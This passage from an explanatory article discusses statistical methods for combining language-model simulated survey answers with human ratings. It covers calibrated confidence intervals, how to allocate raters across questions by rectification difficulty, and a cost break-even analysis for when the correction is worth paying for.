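One method starts with a few simulated answers to each question that people have already answered. It calculates a confidence interval for each question, widens it by a fixed factor, and checks how many of the intervals contain the average human answer. Adding simulated answers narrows the intervals until too many miss the human average. The method stops before that point and uses the same number of simulated answers for the new question. Dividing that number by the widening factor estimates how many human respondents the model is equivalent to.

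Huang and colleagues tested eight models, the newest of which was GPT-5 mini. GPT-4o did best on 385 opinion questions, where it was worth about 58 people. The models also simulated pupils' answers to 412 school mathematics questions, and there each was worth about 20 people or fewer. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 per person for a short online survey, and at that rate 58 people would cost $72.50.

This method widens the confidence interval enough to allow for the model's bias, but it doesn't remove the bias. The guarantee applies to questions on average, not to each one, and the new question must resemble the old ones. A company that tests similar toothpastes every month may have suitable old questions, but one launching a new kind of product probably doesn't.

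### Dividing human raters among questions

If some questions or designs are harder to predict than others, a team can improve its estimates by recruiting more people for those. Ye and Yoganarasimhan call the variance that remains after the best use of the predictions the rectification difficulty, A. When the best λ lies between 0 and 1:

A = variance of human ratings × (1 − R²)

To make the total squared error across all questions as small as possible, the number of people for each question should be proportional to:

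√(importance × A / cost per answer)

Suppose two designs are equally important and cost the same to test, and people's ratings of each have a standard deviation of 1.2. The predictions have a correlation of 0.8 with the ratings of design 1 and are uncorrelated with the ratings of design 2. The square root of A is then 0.72 for design 1 and 1.2 for design 2. The best split of 400 ratings is 150 for design 1 and 250 for design 2, which gives a total squared error about 6% lower than 200 each.

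A team doesn't know A before it collects the ratings. Ye and Yoganarasimhan trained a program on earlier surveys to predict A from a question's wording. In simulated studies, using these predictions to decide how many people answer each question reduced the squared error by 11.4% in the digital-twin data and 10.5% in the political survey, compared with assigning equal numbers of people to each question and using no model. Using the model but keeping the numbers equal reduced the error by only 3.6% and 1.5%. If the program predicts A poorly, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

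Much of this benefit may not require a language model. In the digital-twin data, the predictions reduced the variance by only 4.1% on average, so A mostly reflected how much people disagreed. A team could instead collect more ratings where earlier surveys showed wide disagreement, though Ye and Yoganarasimhan report that their method did better than this simpler rule. Neither approach helps if everyone in a study rates every design, because each design then gets the same number of ratings.

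### When the correction is worth the trouble

A team with enough human raters to correct the model can already get an unbiased estimate from those raters alone. If 100 people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the 95% confidence interval is their average plus or minus 0.24 points. Adding model predictions that have a correlation of 0.3 with the human ratings would reduce that margin to 0.22. A team that requires an average of at least 4 to release a product would reject one that averaged 3.3 with either margin.

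In the study by Krsteski and colleagues, too, most of the improvement from correction came from asking 100 people. Uncorrected simulations missed the true average by 35–86%, depending on the method, and corrected ones missed it by 3–5%. But λ averaged only 0.05 to 0.3, so the corrected estimates were mostly the human averages.

Whether the extra precision is worth paying for depends on the price of human answers. Suppose the correction costs $600, made up of $100 for 50,000 predictions at $0.002 each and $500 for ten hours of work. It pays for itself when:

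number of people × gain × price per person > $600

With 100 people at $8 each and a gain of 10%, the correction replaces ten people and saves $80, far less than it costs. The table shows how large a study must be to break even.

| Price per person | People needed at a 10% gain | People needed at a 3% gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 | 4,800 | 16,000 |
| $8 | 750 | 2,500 |
| $30 | 200 | 667 |

The calculation assumes that the file is much larger than the sample, so the biggest studies would need more than 50,000 predictions. Predictions from detailed personas would also cost far more than $0.002 each. At $0.15 each, the 50,000 predictions alone would cost $7,500.

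For a short online rating study, recruiting a few more people is usually cheaper and simpler than correcting simulated ratings. The correction makes more sense for a large survey with expensive respondents, especially if the organisation already has informative records. It can also help when a result is close to a threshold and the team can't recruit anyone else. In Wei and Zhu's calculated example, a study needed about 1,550 people to reach statistical significance, but only about 1,150 with predictions that explained 30% of the variation in answers. Predictions that good would have a correlation of about 0.55 with the answers, which is higher than language models have usually achieved.

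In a survey with many questions, predictions can save fewer respondents than the average gain per question suggests. Each respondent usually answers all the questions, so the team can recruit fewer people only if the predictions help with every question that needs the full sample. In the digital-twin data, the best λ was zero for 26 of the 68 questions.
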